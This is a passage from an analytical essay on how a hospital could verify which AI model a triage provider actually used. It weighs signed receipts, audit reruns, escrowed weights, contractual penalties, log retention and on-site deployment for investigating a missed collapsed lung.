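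The hospital already has its requests and the answers, so it doesn't need devices on the provider's network to record that traffic. It needs a signed receipt that ties each pair to a hash of the weights, the decoding settings, the seed and the deployment that handled the request. An auditor could then rerun a random 1% of answers, plus any that someone disputes. Cankaya treats a missing record as an outright failure, and the hospital should put the same rule in its contract so that the provider can't hide a violation by deleting the record.

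Reruns are especially useful here because radiologists eventually read every image, so the hospital will learn about most of the collapsed lungs that the service missed. On the earlier figures, there would be four or five such cases a year, so the hospital could rerun all of them. Random checks would deter routine cheating, and these targeted reruns would cover the patients most likely to have been harmed.

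The weakest assumption is that the rerun reproduces the original conditions. If it doesn't, an honest provider may fail the audit. The auditor also needs the right weights, which a provider might refuse to hand over.

### Weights held in escrow

Escrow could overcome that refusal. An independent agent would hold a copy of version 4.1 from the date of the hospital's assessment and run it if a dispute arose. The hospital would never see the weights, and the provider couldn't delete or revise the agent's copy. The agent would also need the system prompt, the decoding settings and the software that prepares the images.

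With escrow, the weakest assumption is that the provider deposited the model the hospital assessed. The escrow agent can test this by running the original assessment images through the deposited copy and comparing the scores. But the copy shows only how version 4.1 would have scored an image, not which model scored it.

### The case for contracts, audits and on-site deployment

A hospital's lawyer might consider verifying the model unnecessary if the contract makes the provider pay $500,000 for every collapsed lung the service misses, whichever model answered. Substituting another model on 2% of requests would save the provider $36.50 a year, at five cents per answer, but add about 0.8 missed cases, costing it $400,000. This penalty is a far stronger deterrent than checking 1% of answers, and it also gives the provider a reason to prevent accidents.

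Even version 4.1 misses three or four collapsed lungs a year, for which the provider would owe about $1.8 million, or $50 per X-ray. Few hospitals would want to pay that much extra for triage. The parties would probably agree to exempt version 4.1's ordinary errors, but then they would again have to establish which model answered. Making the provider pay only for misses above the expected number wouldn't work well either, because the yearly total would vary by about two by chance alone.

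Ordinary logs and audits can also reveal a great deal. After its routing fault, Anthropic could report what share of requests had gone to the wrong servers in the worst hour. An auditor can compare routing logs with deployment records, bills and interviews, and a dishonest provider would have to keep all of them consistent. Audits can cover image preparation, filters and staff decisions, which many technical proofs leave out. Audits are probably better at finding mistakes than at exposing careful deception, since the provider controls most of what the auditor sees.

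The records also have to be kept until someone needs them. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Some OpenAI customers can arrange for no data to be retained. A hospital might choose that option to protect its patients' privacy and so lose records that an investigator would want. Even 90 days is too short for a tumour discovered a year later, so the hospital would have to negotiate longer retention and keep its own copies.

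On-site deployment goes further by removing the provider's opportunity to substitute another model. The hospital runs version 4.1 on machines it controls, hashes the weights when they load and operates the router itself. Zhou and colleagues note that hardware isolation can also protect a provider's model on a customer's machines, which might reassure a triage company that fears its model will be copied.

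But the hospital would then have to maintain the system. The missing scaler in the diabetic-eye system shows how easily an operator could change a model's behaviour without noticing. The weakest assumption would also become that the hospital is honest, rather than that the provider is. After an injury, the hospital may be liable too, and the provider could reasonably ask for proof that hospital staff hadn't altered the records.

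### What investigators could establish

If the hospital had only a contract and the provider's logs, the investigators would start with the name "triage-4.1" and the routing records. An honest provider that had kept those records might find within days that the patient's request had gone to version 4.0. If the provider were lying, the investigators would probably need a witness or a contradiction between records to find out. The patient could still be compensated if the contract covered every missed case.

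Suppose the hospital had checked a random 1% of answers during the eight months before the injury, and all of them, about 240, had passed. If the method recognised every substitute, the investigators could say with 95% confidence that the provider had substituted on no more than about 1.2% of requests. At that rate, the chance that the substitute, rather than version 4.1, had scored a missed collapsed lung would be about 13%. Civil courts often ask only whether a claim is more likely than not, so they might accept that version 4.1 had answered.

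The same standard could be unfair to patients if the checks had revealed cheating. At a substitution rate of 2%, the substitute would have scored about one in five of the missed cases. No patient could show from that figure alone that the substitute had probably scored their X-ray. Every claim based on substitution could therefore fail, even though about a fifth would be correct.

If the model ran on site, the investigators could check the hash recorded when it loaded and rerun the image on the same machine. They would then have to rule out tampering by the hospital.

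An attested receipt from that night would identify the weights directly. If the court suspected that the provider had tampered with its hardware, it could demand a zero-knowledge proof for this one answer. The provider could supply one only if it had served a provable version of the model and kept the request. A valid proof would show that the committed weights could produce the patient's score, even if the hardware was compromised.

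With a signed receipt and an escrowed copy, the agent could run version 4.1 on the patient's X-ray. If the model gave the same low score, the investigators would have good reason to look for the fault in version 4.1, and substitution would no longer matter much to the patient's claim. If the model marked the image urgent, the provider would have to explain why its receipt named a model that gave a different answer.
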